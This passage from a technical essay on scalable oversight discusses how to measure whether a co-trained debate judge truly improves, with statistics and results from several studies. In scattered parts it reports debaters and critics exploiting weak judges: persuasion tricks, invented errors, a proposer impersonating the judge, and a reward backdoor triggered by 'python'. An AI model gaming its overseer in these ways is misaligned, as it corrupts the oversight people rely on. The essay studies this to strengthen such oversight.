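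| Cycling | Rises and then falls, as the judge forgets how to handle old tricks | Rises and falls as old tricks disappear and return | Rises or falls depending on when researchers look |

A shifted threshold is hard to recognise from accuracy alone, so it helps to make separate tables for the share of correct answers each judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the judge has only become more lenient, the values down each column rise in the first table and fall in the second. If it has become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, the values rise in at least one table without a matching fall in the other.

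Ceiling effects can also make a judge's broad improvement look like narrow adaptation. A judge that already gets 97% of the original debates right can gain at most three percentage points on them, so its later progress will appear mainly in its scores on debates between more difficult debaters. One way to check for this is to include harder early debates, where the original judge made enough errors to leave room for improvement.

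Scores above the diagonal, where a judge meets debaters from later in the run, are easy to overrate. Those debaters are more experienced, but they learned to persuade later judges. If they have dropped a trick that only worked on judge 0, judge 0 may do well against them and still be easy to fool. A high score above the diagonal is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same score against a new opponent trained to beat that judge. Similar tables of debaters against debaters instead measure which debater is more persuasive.

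### When predictions change their own data

The accuracy table is closely related to work in learning theory on predictions that affect what they predict. For example, if an app predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of models whose predictions influence the data they are later tested on. A co-trained judge fits this description, since its verdicts determine what the debaters learn to write.

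They write D(θ) for the data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(Z; θ′) for the loss of a model with parameters θ′ on a case Z. Their *decoupled performative risk* is

DPR(θ, θ′) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ′) over cases Z drawn from D(θ).

DPR's first argument is the model that shapes the data, and its second is the model scored on that data. This is the accuracy table with loss instead of accuracy, and rows and columns swapped. Each diagonal entry, DPR(θ, θ), is a model's loss on the data it brings about, called its performative risk.

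In a later survey with the same main title, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split this risk into two parts. When a new model θ replaces an old model φ, the change in performative risk is

[DPR(φ, θ) − DPR(φ, φ)] + [DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(φ, θ)].

The first mechanism is called learning, because the new model predicts the existing data better. The second is called steering, because the new model shifts the data towards cases that are easier for it to predict. When the judge changes first, learning is the judge's part of the change and steering is the debaters' part.

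A small example from Perdomo and colleagues shows that steering can account for more than the whole improvement. A model predicts the outcome of a biased coin, given a clue X that is either +1 or −1. It gives heads a probability of ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so it depends partly on the model's own prediction, with ε setting the strength of the influence. The loss of model θ on data shaped by model φ, measured by squared error, is

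¼ − 2θ(μ + εφ) + θ².

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a model with φ = 0.25 predicts heads with probability 75% when X is +1. This is exactly right, because the prediction itself makes the true probability 75%. The model's loss is 0.1875. A model with θ = ⅓ predicts 83%, and its loss on the first model's data is higher, at 0.1944. But when it replaces the first model, its more extreme predictions raise the true probability to about 77%, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Its loss on the new data is 0.1833, lower than that of the accurate model it replaced.

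A judge could improve its training numbers in the same way. If it rewarded debaters for exaggerating their confidence in correct answers and showing hesitation about wrong ones, the debates would become easier to judge, even if the judge had become worse at judging ordinary debates. Whether this counts as progress depends on the purpose. Making debates easier to judge is useful if the debaters keep behaving that way, but it doesn't protect against debaters that don't.

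The first model in the coin example is what Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable, because no other model does better on the data it produces. Retraining would leave it unchanged, even though another model would have a lower loss on the data that model would itself produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers. So if a co-trained judge's training curve has levelled off, that does not show the judge is as good as it could be.

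In a simulation of loan applicants who adjust their applications to suit a bank's credit model, Perdomo and colleagues also plotted the effect of each retraining separately from the effect of the applicants' response. A similar plot for a co-trained run would split every step along the diagonal:

A(t+1, t+1) − A(t, t) = [A(t+1, t) − A(t, t)] + [A(t+1, t+1) − A(t+1, t)].

This requires only one extra cell per step, far fewer than the full table. However, adding up the judge's gains over many steps can greatly overstate its progress. Suppose each update raises the judge's score on the current debates by five points, and the debaters' next update lowers it by five. After ten rounds the judge's gains add up to 50 points, even if it has only been cycling through the same strategies. Ruling this out requires a few comparisons between distant checkpoints.

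The debaters in a co-trained run keep what they learned from earlier judges. If the judge returned to exactly the parameters it had at step 100, it would face different debaters from the ones it faced then. The theory's assumption that using the same model always leads to the same data therefore rarely holds. This is why the accuracy table needs a separate index for the debaters, and why cycling can be hard to see by looking only at the judge.

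### Re-marking old exam scripts

People who run large examinations have dealt with judges whose standards change for decades. If average scores on an essay question rise from one year to another, the students may have improved or the markers may have become more generous. Specialists call the second possibility rater drift.

TIMSS, an international study of school mathematics and science, measures trends by repeating some questions from one round to the next. *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024) explains that the scoring guides for these questions must stay the same and that markers must apply them in the same way. To check that marking is consistent, current markers rescore a sample of old scripts. In the 2019 round, the new scores for fourth-grade mathematics matched the old ones exactly 97% of the time, on average across countries (TIMSS & PIRLS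 International Study Center, *TIMSS 2019 Trend Scoring Reliability for Human Scored Items*).

Re-marking old scripts compares A(0,0) with A(1,0), two cells in the same column. The other missing cell, the old markers' scores for new scripts, is much harder to obtain because people can't go back to marking as they did four years ago. AI researchers have an advantage over examiners here because they can reload a saved checkpoint of the judge.

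The US National Center for Education Statistics uses a simple test for drift in its national assessment of school achievement. As described in NCES's *t statistics*, it takes the difference between the new and old score for each script, and calculates

T = (average difference) / (standard deviation of the differences / √N),

where N is the number of scripts. If T falls outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5, the markers stop until their supervisors have found out why.

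The same formula works for two judge checkpoints, with a score of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one. If both judge the same 1,000 debates, and the later one corrects 60 of the earlier one's mistakes but makes 40 new ones, its accuracy is two percentage points higher and T is about 2.0. Only the 100 debates on which exactly one judge was right affect the difference, so this comparison is usually more precise than one between separate sets of debates. A threshold of 1.5 would be too low for a claim of progress, though. NCES estimates that it gives a false alarm about 15% of the time when there are many scripts, which is acceptable when a false alarm only pauses marking.

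Examiners also need to know how much markers disagree when there is no drift. NCES expects agreement between years to be about as high as agreement between two markers in the earlier year. That agreement can be close to 100% for a simple mathematics question and as low as 60% for a complex piece of writing. A language model can also give different verdicts on the same debate if its output is partly random. Running the original judge twice on the same debates shows how many changed verdicts to expect by chance.

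How researchers choose the old scripts can bias the result. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an extreme example in which a script is equally likely to receive a 1 or a 2 at the second marking, whatever it received at the first. If half the chosen scripts originally got a 1 and half a 2, the average stays at 1.5 and there appears to be no drift. If 90% originally got a 2, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5, and the new markers appear stricter. If 80% originally got a 1, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and the same markers appear more lenient.

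The equivalent mistake with an accuracy table is to test a new judge on debates that the old judge got wrong. The old judge's accuracy on these debates is zero by selection, so the new judge can only match or beat it, even if the two are equally good and make different mistakes. Choosing debates without regard to any judge's verdict avoids the problem. To study the old judge's failures specifically, researchers can adapt the method that Donoghue and Sgammato recommend, which compares the new scores with a second set of scores from the original occasion. They would run the old judge again on the same debates and count only the new judge's improvement over that second attempt.

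## Testing the judge on questions with known answers

To fill in any cell of the accuracy table, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. A judge that learned the answers in training can score well without following the debate. Researchers therefore usually use a held-out set, a group of questions they set aside before the run and never use to update the judge or the debaters.

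### Anthropic's 2023 experiment

The Claude 2 experiment in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* is an early test of a co-trained judge on questions with known answers. The questions came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset. People wrote and checked its multiple-choice questions after reading the full passages, which were several thousand words long. Other people, working under tight time limits, could answer only half of the questions.

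Radhakrishnan showed the passage to the debater but not to the judge. He cut the four answer options to two, the correct one and the most plausible wrong one. The debater argued for each answer without responding to its argument for the other, though it could try to anticipate objections. An automatic check then compared every quotation with the passage and marked it verified or unverified, and Radhakrishnan told the judge to trust only the verified ones.

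One question asks where a character named Dan took another named Blote. The argument for the wrong answer, a time machine factory, contained several verified quotations. The right answer was a prison, but the check had marked the key quotation, about passing through a barred door, as unverified. A judge that only counted verified quotations would have chosen the factory.

There were 1,586 training questions and 500 held-out questions, chosen at random. Besides the difference between the judge's raw scores, the debaters' reward included a score from a preference model, which estimates how much people would like a text. Radhakrishnan later found that training worked about as well without the preference model.

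A second model, the blind judge, saw the question and the two options but no arguments. It trained on the same questions and answers as the main judge. On the held-out questions, the two scored as follows:

| Training step | Judge | Blind judge | Judge's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

In initial experiments without judge training, the debater learned to open its arguments for wrong answers by conceding that the other answer might look right "at first glance". Radhakrishnan says this stopped being a problem once the judge was trained in parallel with the debater. But the run lasted only 50 steps, and the debater might have learned new tricks in a longer one.

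### What the blind judge rules out

Random guessing would be right half the time, so at step 0 the judge was 23 points better than chance. The blind judge, which read no arguments, was 17 points better than chance, so only the other six points can be credited to the debate. The blind judge may have used clues in the wording of the options, or some of the stories may have been in Claude 2's training data, since they come from the public library Project Gutenberg.

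The blind judge was trained too, so its accuracy helps show whether the main judge improved by learning shortcuts. Suppose that correct options tend to be longer than wrong ones. The main judge could learn this from the training questions and improve on the held-out ones without getting better at evaluating arguments. The blind judge would learn it as well, and its accuracy would also rise. Because its accuracy stayed at about 67%, shortcuts of this kind probably don't explain the main judge's gain.

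The blind judge can't detect shortcuts in the arguments themselves. If arguments for correct answers usually contain more verified quotations, the judge may have learned to count them. That shortcut would stop working once debaters padded arguments for wrong answers with irrelevant quotations. Researchers could check for this by training another control judge that sees only surface features, such as each argument's length and number of verified quotations.

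Information may also have leaked through the stories. QuALITY has many questions per story. *L-Eval* (2023), a collection of tests with long documents, took 202 questions from only 20 of its stories. Radhakrishnan selected held-out questions at random, so the judge had probably read quotations from some of the same stories during training. We can't tell from the blind judge's flat score whether this helped, because the blind judge never saw quotations. Holding out whole stories would be a way to find out.

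### What the average over debaters hides

Each of the judge's three accuracies is an average over the same pool of debaters from different stages of training, so it is the average of a row in the accuracy table, not a cell on the diagonal. Using the same pool makes it unlikely that accuracy rose because the debates got easier. The control is imperfect because some debaters used best-of-N sampling, which means writing N arguments and submitting the one that a judge finds most convincing. The judge that picked the argument also gave the verdict, so different judges may have read different arguments from the same debater.

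But an average can't show which debaters the judge improved against. If the pool contained equal numbers of debates from steps 0, 25 and 50, a gain of 4.6 points could mean 4.6 points against each debater, or no gain against the first, 4.6 against the second and 9.2 against the third. The second pattern would suggest that the judge had adapted to the later debaters.

Radhakrishnan therefore also plotted accuracy against the debaters' Elo ratings. Elo is a rescaled Bradley–Terry model in which a debater with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time. Bowman says in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a set of slides about this and related work, that the debaters gained about 100 points. Radhakrishnan had hoped that accuracy would rise with debater strength, most of all for the step-50 judge, but saw no strong effect. This was disappointing for debate, but also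 some evidence against narrow adaptation, which would have made the step-50 judge's advantage largest when judging the strongest debaters.

The average accuracies come only from debates between equally strong debaters. Another plot showed how accuracy depends on the Elo difference between the honest debater, who has the right answer, and the dishonest debater, who has the wrong one. Accuracy fell considerably when the dishonest debater was stronger, although the step-50 judge did notably better than the earlier ones.

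Some of this dependence is inevitable, because the ratings come from wins and the judge is right whenever the honest debater wins. The useful quantity is the advantage that comes from having the right answer. If d is the honest debater's rating minus the dishonest one's, and t is the value of being right in Elo points, then

accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + t)/400)).

With evenly matched debaters, an accuracy of 73.1% corresponds to t ≈ 174, and 77.7% to t ≈ 217. If the dishonest debater were 100 points stronger, the formula gives accuracies of about 60% and 66%. These are rough estimates from the averages, but they show how much less reliable a judge may be when the stronger debater argues for the wrong answer.

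### Why the questions must be new, not only the debates

The judge needs to be tested on questions that were not in its training set, because it may be more accurate on its training questions even when the debates about them are new. In the experiments on the shelf life of judges, Singh, Xu and colleagues tested their trained judges on new answers to math problems from the training set and to problems the judges had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen problems in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, it was lower on unseen questions in all 12 comparisons, by 1.2 to 4.5 points.

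Each untrained judge's scores on the two sets of math problems were less than two points apart, so the unseen problems weren't simply harder. More likely, the judges remembered something about the training problems, perhaps the correct answers, and could check which of the two solutions reached them. In the worst case, training raised Mistral-24B's accuracy by 33.1 points on new problems and 43.6 on the ones it had trained on, so about a quarter of the apparent gain was specific to those problems.

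This is a particular problem for measuring progress, because the advantage on familiar questions can grow during the run. When Singh, Xu and colleagues gave their DPO judges another pass of training on stronger models' answers, accuracy on those answers changed as follows:

| Judge | Change on familiar problems | Change on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.5 | +3.3 |
| Ministral-8B | +3.0 | 0.0 |
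| Mistral-24B | +3.3 | +0.7 |

Someone who tested only on familiar problems would have concluded that all three judges had improved by similar amounts. That test would have been even more misleading for Mistral-24B on weaker models' answers, where the extra training raised its accuracy by 1.7 points on familiar problems but lowered it by 1.7 points on new ones.

Researchers should also choose the questions once, before the run, rather than again at each checkpoint. Singh, Xu and colleagues could use a problem only if a model solved it in some of its 20 attempts and failed in others. This left 36% of the problems for Gemma-2-9B, a weak model that failed many of the hard ones every time, and 47% for Llama-3.3-70B, which solved many of the easy ones every time. If researchers reapplied a similar filter at each checkpoint, the questions would get harder as the debaters improved.

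### Fixed test sets and current debates

It is best to test the judge on both saved debates about the chosen questions and new ones by the current debaters. Saved debates isolate changes in the judge, but they don't contain any tactics the debaters have learned since. New debates include those tactics, but the judge's score then depends on the debaters as well.

An experiment without debaters shows how different the results can be. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to solve math problems and judge its own solutions, without giving it any correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer became the provisional label. As a judge, the model learned to accept solutions with that answer and reject solutions with a rare one. The researchers also used its verdicts to decide which provisional labels were reliable enough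 for training.

Pan and colleagues measured how well the trained models judged their own solutions to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They also used the math section of RewardBench, a public collection of labelled answers for testing judges. The table shows the results before and after training, with the share of the models' own first attempts that were correct:

| Model | Own solutions correct | Judge accuracy on own solutions | RewardBench score |
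|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.5% → 69.0% | 55.8% → 81.2% | 46.8 → 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.7% → 55.9% | 57.0% → 77.2% | 58.6 → 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.1% → 76.8% | 54.0% → 86.5% | 49.7 → 60.9 |

Accuracy on the models' own solutions rose by 20 to 33 points, but RewardBench scores rose by only 10 to 11. These gains aren't directly comparable, because RewardBench may be harder. The models also wrote more correct solutions after training, which makes it easier to score well on those solutions by accepting almost everything. For Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy of a judge that accepted every solution would have risen from 50.1% to 76.8%, a gain of 26.7 points, compared with 32.5 points for the actual judge.

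There is still good evidence that the judges improved. RewardBench was the same before and after training, so easier solutions can't explain the higher scores. Some of the gain in the two Qwen models might have come from learning the required answer format, since they hadn't been tuned to follow instructions. But Llama had been, and it gained just as much. Pan and colleagues found that the share of wrong solutions that Qwen3-1.7B rejected rose during training from about 22% to nearly 50%, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed at about 5%. If the model had only become more willing to reject solutions, both shares would have risen.

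Whenever the share of correct answers is far from half, it is useful to compare the judge with one that always gives the same verdict. On the much harder AIME 2024 problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy as a judge rose from 12.9% to 58.8%, but only 14.6% of its solutions were correct after training, so rejecting all of them would have scored about 85%. Researchers still should not aim for constant rejection. In a variant without balanced training examples, the judge learned to reject nearly everything, and the model's ability to solve problems then collapsed too.

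Youden's J is the share of correct answers the judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. It doesn't depend on what share of the answers are correct, and it is 0 for any judge that ignores their content, including one that always accepts. *When does debate help a weak judge* recalculated its results with J after a reader objected that macro-F1 could favour debate over consultancy, and all five significant benefits remained.

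But J can still change when only the verdict threshold changes. In the earlier example of a judge that became more lenient, accuracy rose from 74% to about 90% while J fell from 0.40 to 0.15, even though the judge's underlying ability to tell right answers from wrong ones may not have changed. Reporting both shares along with J is therefore safest.

### How large a gain has to be

Even a well-designed test would give a slightly different result with another set of questions. If a judge gives one verdict on each of n questions and has accuracy p, the standard error is

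SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of a judge's measured accuracy is about 1.9 percentage points at 75% accuracy on 500 questions. The standard error of the difference between two judges tested on separate sets of that size is about 2.7 points. The rise from 73.1% to 77.7% in the Anthropic experiment is 4.6 points, or 1.7 standard errors. If the judge hadn't changed at all, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time.

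This calculation is too pessimistic, because all the judges answered the same 500 questions. That allows a paired comparison, like the one examiners use to test for drift. For verdicts that are either right or wrong, its standard error is

SE = √((c − g²)/n),

where c is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two judges is right, and g is the gain. For a gain of 4.6 points on 500 questions:

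| Questions on which exactly one judge is right | Standard error | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 37%, as for unrelated judges | 2.7 points | 1.7 |
| 25% | 2.2 points | 2.1 |
| 15% | 1.7 points | 2.7 |
| 10% | 1.4 points | 3.3 |

The update doesn't give this share for its judges. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares many pairs of language models and suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. That would be 1.9 points here, making the gain about 2.4 standard errors. Two checkpoints of the same judge probably agree more often than two different models, so the gain is probably real. The rise of 1.6 points in the first 25 steps is too small to interpret.

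The judge's lead over the blind judge at step 50 is clearer, at nearly four standard errors even without pairing. The growth of that lead from 5.9 to 10.7 points is much less certain, because it depends on four separate accuracies and has a standard error of about four points without pairing.

Running several debates on each question makes the results more precise, but only up to a point, because it reduces the effect of randomness in what the models write but not of randomness in which questions were chosen. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Making four attempts per question instead of one halves the variance (the square of the standard error), but even unlimited attempts would reduce it by only two-thirds.

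Verdicts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the common mistake of counting every debate as a separate question makes the standard error look too small. With ten debaters and 500 questions, there would be 5,000 verdicts, and the standard error would appear to be 0.6 points when it could be as high as 1.9. Researchers can average the verdicts on each question first, or estimate the error by repeatedly resampling whole questions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. That paper also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

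Questions about the same story can be related in the same way. For paired differences, Miller's correction is equivalent to

SE = (1/n) √(Σ_s D_s²),

where D_s is the sum, over all questions about story s, of each question's difference minus the average difference. If the judge's gains come mainly from a few stories, some of these sums are large and so is the error. On two other reading-comprehension tests, Miller found that grouping questions by passage increased the standard error of a single score by a factor of 1.1 in one case and 3 in the other. With a factor of 1.1, the judge's gain would still be about 2.2 standard errors. With a factor of 3, it would be less than one.

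A training curve can look smooth even when its error is large. Wang points out that such curves use the same questions at every step, so their wobbles reflect only the randomness in the model's answers. A curve that rises steadily could still look different on other questions. When the model's randomness is the larger source of error, averaging over neighbouring checkpoints can help a lot. In Wang's comparison of two training runs on 500 programming problems, the paired difference rose from 1.7 standard errors with one answer per problem to 3.5 when Wang averaged the results over five consecutive checkpoints.

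Before the run, it is best to work out how many questions are needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain g at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 7.8 × c/g² questions, where c is the fraction of questions that exactly one of the two judges gets right. If c is 15%, detecting a gain of three points takes about 1,300 questions. The same reasoning applies to results that show no effect. Elasky and colleagues calculated that, for the two pairings where debate made no measurable difference, they could reliably have detected only effects of at least about three to five points in macro-F1.

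### When the answer key is wrong

Ground truth is only as good as the process that produced it. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a judge with true accuracy a on two-option questions will have a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge would score 95%, and a real gain of five points would appear as 4.5. Random errors of this size matter little until the judge is very good. People answered 93.5% of QuALITY questions correctly, so the judge's 77.7% was probably well below the limit set by wrong labels, although *L-Eval* had to correct or delete some questions with annotation errors.

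Systematic errors are worse because they can make a better judge score lower. Elasky and colleagues abandoned three datasets, BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math, because too many of their labels were unreliable. BigCodeBench consists of 1,140 programming tasks with automatic tests, and an audit found possible problems in 57% of them. One task asked for a list of dates that included both the first and the last day. There are ten dates from 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge rightly accepted them but was marked wrong because of the faulty label.

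Such cases had already distorted an earlier study by the same group, in which the judge accepted 90% of supposedly wrong programs with debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the program. The group later traced the difference to faulty tasks and tests. Debate can make this problem worse, because a critic can earn a reward by pointing out that a correct program will fail a faulty test.

Wrong labels are a further problem for a co-trained judge because it learns from them. If the training and held-out questions contain the same kind of mistake, the judge can learn to reproduce it, which raises its measured accuracy while lowering its real accuracy. People who check the labels therefore need evidence from outside the process that created them.

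Researchers can also bias the scores through their choice of labels to check. Elasky and colleagues used debate transcripts to find suspicious tasks, which is efficient. But if researchers recheck only the questions on which the latest judge disagreed with the label, every correction will raise that judge's score, while wrong labels that the judge agreed with will remain. To avoid this bias, they can also check a random sample and rescore every checkpoint with the corrected labels.

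### Using the same questions again and again

A held-out set gradually loses its value if researchers keep making decisions based on it. They might stop the run when held-out accuracy peaks, change the judge's learning rate after a disappointing result, or try several prompts and keep the best. The judge never trains on the questions, but the people running the experiment choose whatever happens to work on them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the usual statistical guarantees then no longer apply, because the model now depends on the test data.

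The effect can be as large as the gains researchers hope to measure. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 75%, and each measurement has an independent error of 1.9 points. The best of the 20 will score about 78.6% on average, which looks like an improvement of 3.6 points. In practice, checkpoints from the same run make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation would be smaller but not zero.

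Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which researchers query instead of looking at the held-out data directly. When a result on the training data is close to the result on the held-out data, Thresholdout reports only that they agree. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. Because each answer reveals little about the held-out questions, researchers can make a very large number of queries before they start to overfit.

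However, the two results can differ only a much smaller number of times. This makes the method a poor fit for a co-trained judge, which may do better on its training questions than on the held-out ones at every checkpoint, as most of the judges in the shelf-life experiments did. A simpler precaution is to split the held-out questions into two parts before the run. Researchers can consult one part as often as they like while making decisions, and use the other only once, on checkpoints they have already chosen. The Anthropic experiment reported accuracies on its 500 validation questions and had no separate final test set. This mattered less with only three judge checkpoints to choose from, but a longer run with many more decisions would need one.

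## Judge accuracy and answer accuracy can move apart

Researchers can use questions with known answers to grade the judge's verdicts or the answers the proposer learns to give. In some experiments the two improve together, as expected when accurate verdicts reward correct answers. But the answers can keep improving while the judge gets much less accurate, and the proposer can learn nothing from a judge that is right nine times out of ten.

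Kenton and colleagues discard the debate at deployment, so answer accuracy measures what the training is meant to achieve. Judge accuracy measures the quality of the reward during training, and becomes a goal itself only if someone plans to keep using the judge.

### Verdicts and answers that worsened together

Kenton and colleagues randomly split a private set of mathematics problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, into training and validation halves. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

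Both debaters reasoned privately before writing, and the judge saw only the solution and the critique. For comparison, some runs had no critic, and one run replaced the judge with an automatic check against the correct answer. That run gives a rough upper limit on what better verdicts could achieve. All the other runs used correct answers only to measure progress.

The correlation they report between verdicts and ground truth is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It comes from four counts, which together form a confusion matrix. In the earlier example of 100 answers, of which 70 were correct, the counts are:

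| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 65 (true positives, TP) | 5 (false negatives, FN) |
| Answer is wrong | 20 (false positives, FP) | 10 (true negatives, TN) |

The coefficient is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Here the MCC is (65 × 10 − 20 × 5) / √(85 × 70 × 30 × 15) = 550 / 1,636, or about 0.34. For a judge that accepted everything, the formula would give 0/0, which is set to 0 by convention. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend the measure because it is high only when a classifier does well in all four cells.

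The MCC is not completely independent of the proposer, though. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, work on predicting the effects of chemical compounds, and show that the MCC changes with the share of positive cases. In one of their examples it rises even though the model has become worse at recognising both positives and negatives. For a judge, the relationship is

MCC = J × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))),

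where J is Youden's J, p is the share of answers that are correct and q is the share that the judge accepts. If the proposer in the example improved from 70% to 90% correct, and the judge kept accepting 93% of correct answers and rejecting 33% of wrong ones, the MCC would fall from 0.34 to 0.26. Between 65% and 73% correct, roughly the range in which the proposer without a critic improved, it would change by less than 0.01. A shift of that size could not explain a steady decline.

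Without a critic, the MCC declined steadily while the reward rose and answer accuracy eventually fell. Although the judge's parameters never changed, its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The reward also rose on held-out validation problems, so checking it there did not reveal the trouble. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each question.

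With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Peak answer accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training on true answers. Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the gap between having no critic and having the correct answers.

The 45% is a rough figure because it divides one small difference by another and relies on a single run on true answers. If that run had peaked at 75.9%, the lower bound of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. If debate had peaked at 73.7%, its own lower bound, the share would be 23%. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent.

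How answer accuracy changes after its peak may matter more than how high the peak is, because on tasks without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop a run that was about to get worse. With debate, answer accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Cross-play between checkpoints also suggested that both players had roughly stopped improving by then.

In the results so far, judge accuracy and answer accuracy moved together. They diverged in one variation, in which the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. They also told the proposer to give wrong answers and the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. Training soon overrode the proposer's instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. But the critic kept inventing errors, and the judge believed it. The judge's MCC was worse than with ordinary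 prompts, but peak answer accuracy was about the same.

### A worse judge and better answers

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment in which the answers improved while the critic increasingly exploited the judge. The proposer and critic, both copies of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-30B, debated some of the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which was kept frozen. The effect was clearest in the version where the critic spoke twice and had the last word.

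After the first 50 training steps, judge accuracy fell sharply, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in emotive language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer at first, then called the solution incorrect in its final speech. Yet answer accuracy on held-out problems kept rising, reaching a level between the results of training without a critic and training on true answers. Each method was run only once, so the ranking is uncertain. A stronger judge also began to reject more correct solutions, but more gradually.

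The answers can improve in this situation because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose that the judge accepts a correct attempt with probability s and a wrong one with probability f, and that a share p of the attempts are correct. The average reward is ps + (1 − p)f. Subtracting it from the expected reward of each kind of attempt gives

correct attempt: s − [ps + (1 − p)f] = (1 − p)(s − f)

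wrong attempt: f − [ps + (1 − p)f] = −p(s − f).

Only the difference s − f matters, and this is Youden's J for that problem. If the judge lowers its scores for all attempts equally, the average falls by the same amount, so the change cancels out.

Suppose that 80% of attempts are correct, and that the judge at first accepts 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 84%. Later, the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones. Its accuracy is now 35%, worse than a coin flip, but it is still four times as likely to accept a correct attempt as a wrong one. J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, has fallen from 0.5 to 0.15, so training still favours correct answers, but only about 30% as strongly as before.

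Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this reasoning to a whole training run. In their model, the share of wrong answers w changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²,

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model gives some correct and some wrong answers. If J is above zero, wrong answers gradually disappear. At zero they drift, and below zero they take over. The researchers tested this by adding random errors to the rewards of a model that was learning to write Python programs, and the direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted.

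A weak signal still lowers the accuracy a model reaches in a run of limited length. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports the accuracies from that experiment at J = 0.3. The model reached 20.8% with error-free rewards, 14.6% when most of the errors were wrong programs being accepted, and 16.0% when most were correct programs being rejected.

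The formula also assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but that a model can do far more damage if it learns how to get wrong answers accepted. In one experiment they describe, researchers altered the reward so that wrong answers passed if they contained the trigger "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the unaltered reward. At the start of such a run, correct answers can still score better than wrong ones on average, but the model only has to find the wrong answers that always pass.

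This probably explains why the two mathematics experiments turned out differently. The proposer without a critic learned to win with a wrong answer by impersonating the judge. The Qwen proposer faced a critic that made the judge too harsh, and it had no comparable trick to get around this, so a correct solution remained its best chance of winning.

The proposer can't learn from a judge that is too harsh. If the judge rejects everything, J is zero and the verdicts carry no information. Answer accuracy collapsed in the preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues in which the critic won almost every debate.

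With a co-trained judge, J can also change because the judge's own updates alter how often it accepts each kind of answer. Rad and colleagues note that J can drift this way when the model and the source of its reward evolve together. Their formula still gives the direction of learning at each moment, but a positive J early in the run doesn't guarantee that it will stay positive.

### Accurate verdicts that teach nothing

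A judge can also be accurate without helping the proposer improve its answers. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and the proposer gets 90% of the easy ones right and 10% of the hard ones. A judge that accepts every answer to an easy problem and rejects every answer to a hard one has an accuracy of 90% and an MCC of 0.8. But it gives all attempts at the same problem the same reward, so the proposer learns nothing from them.

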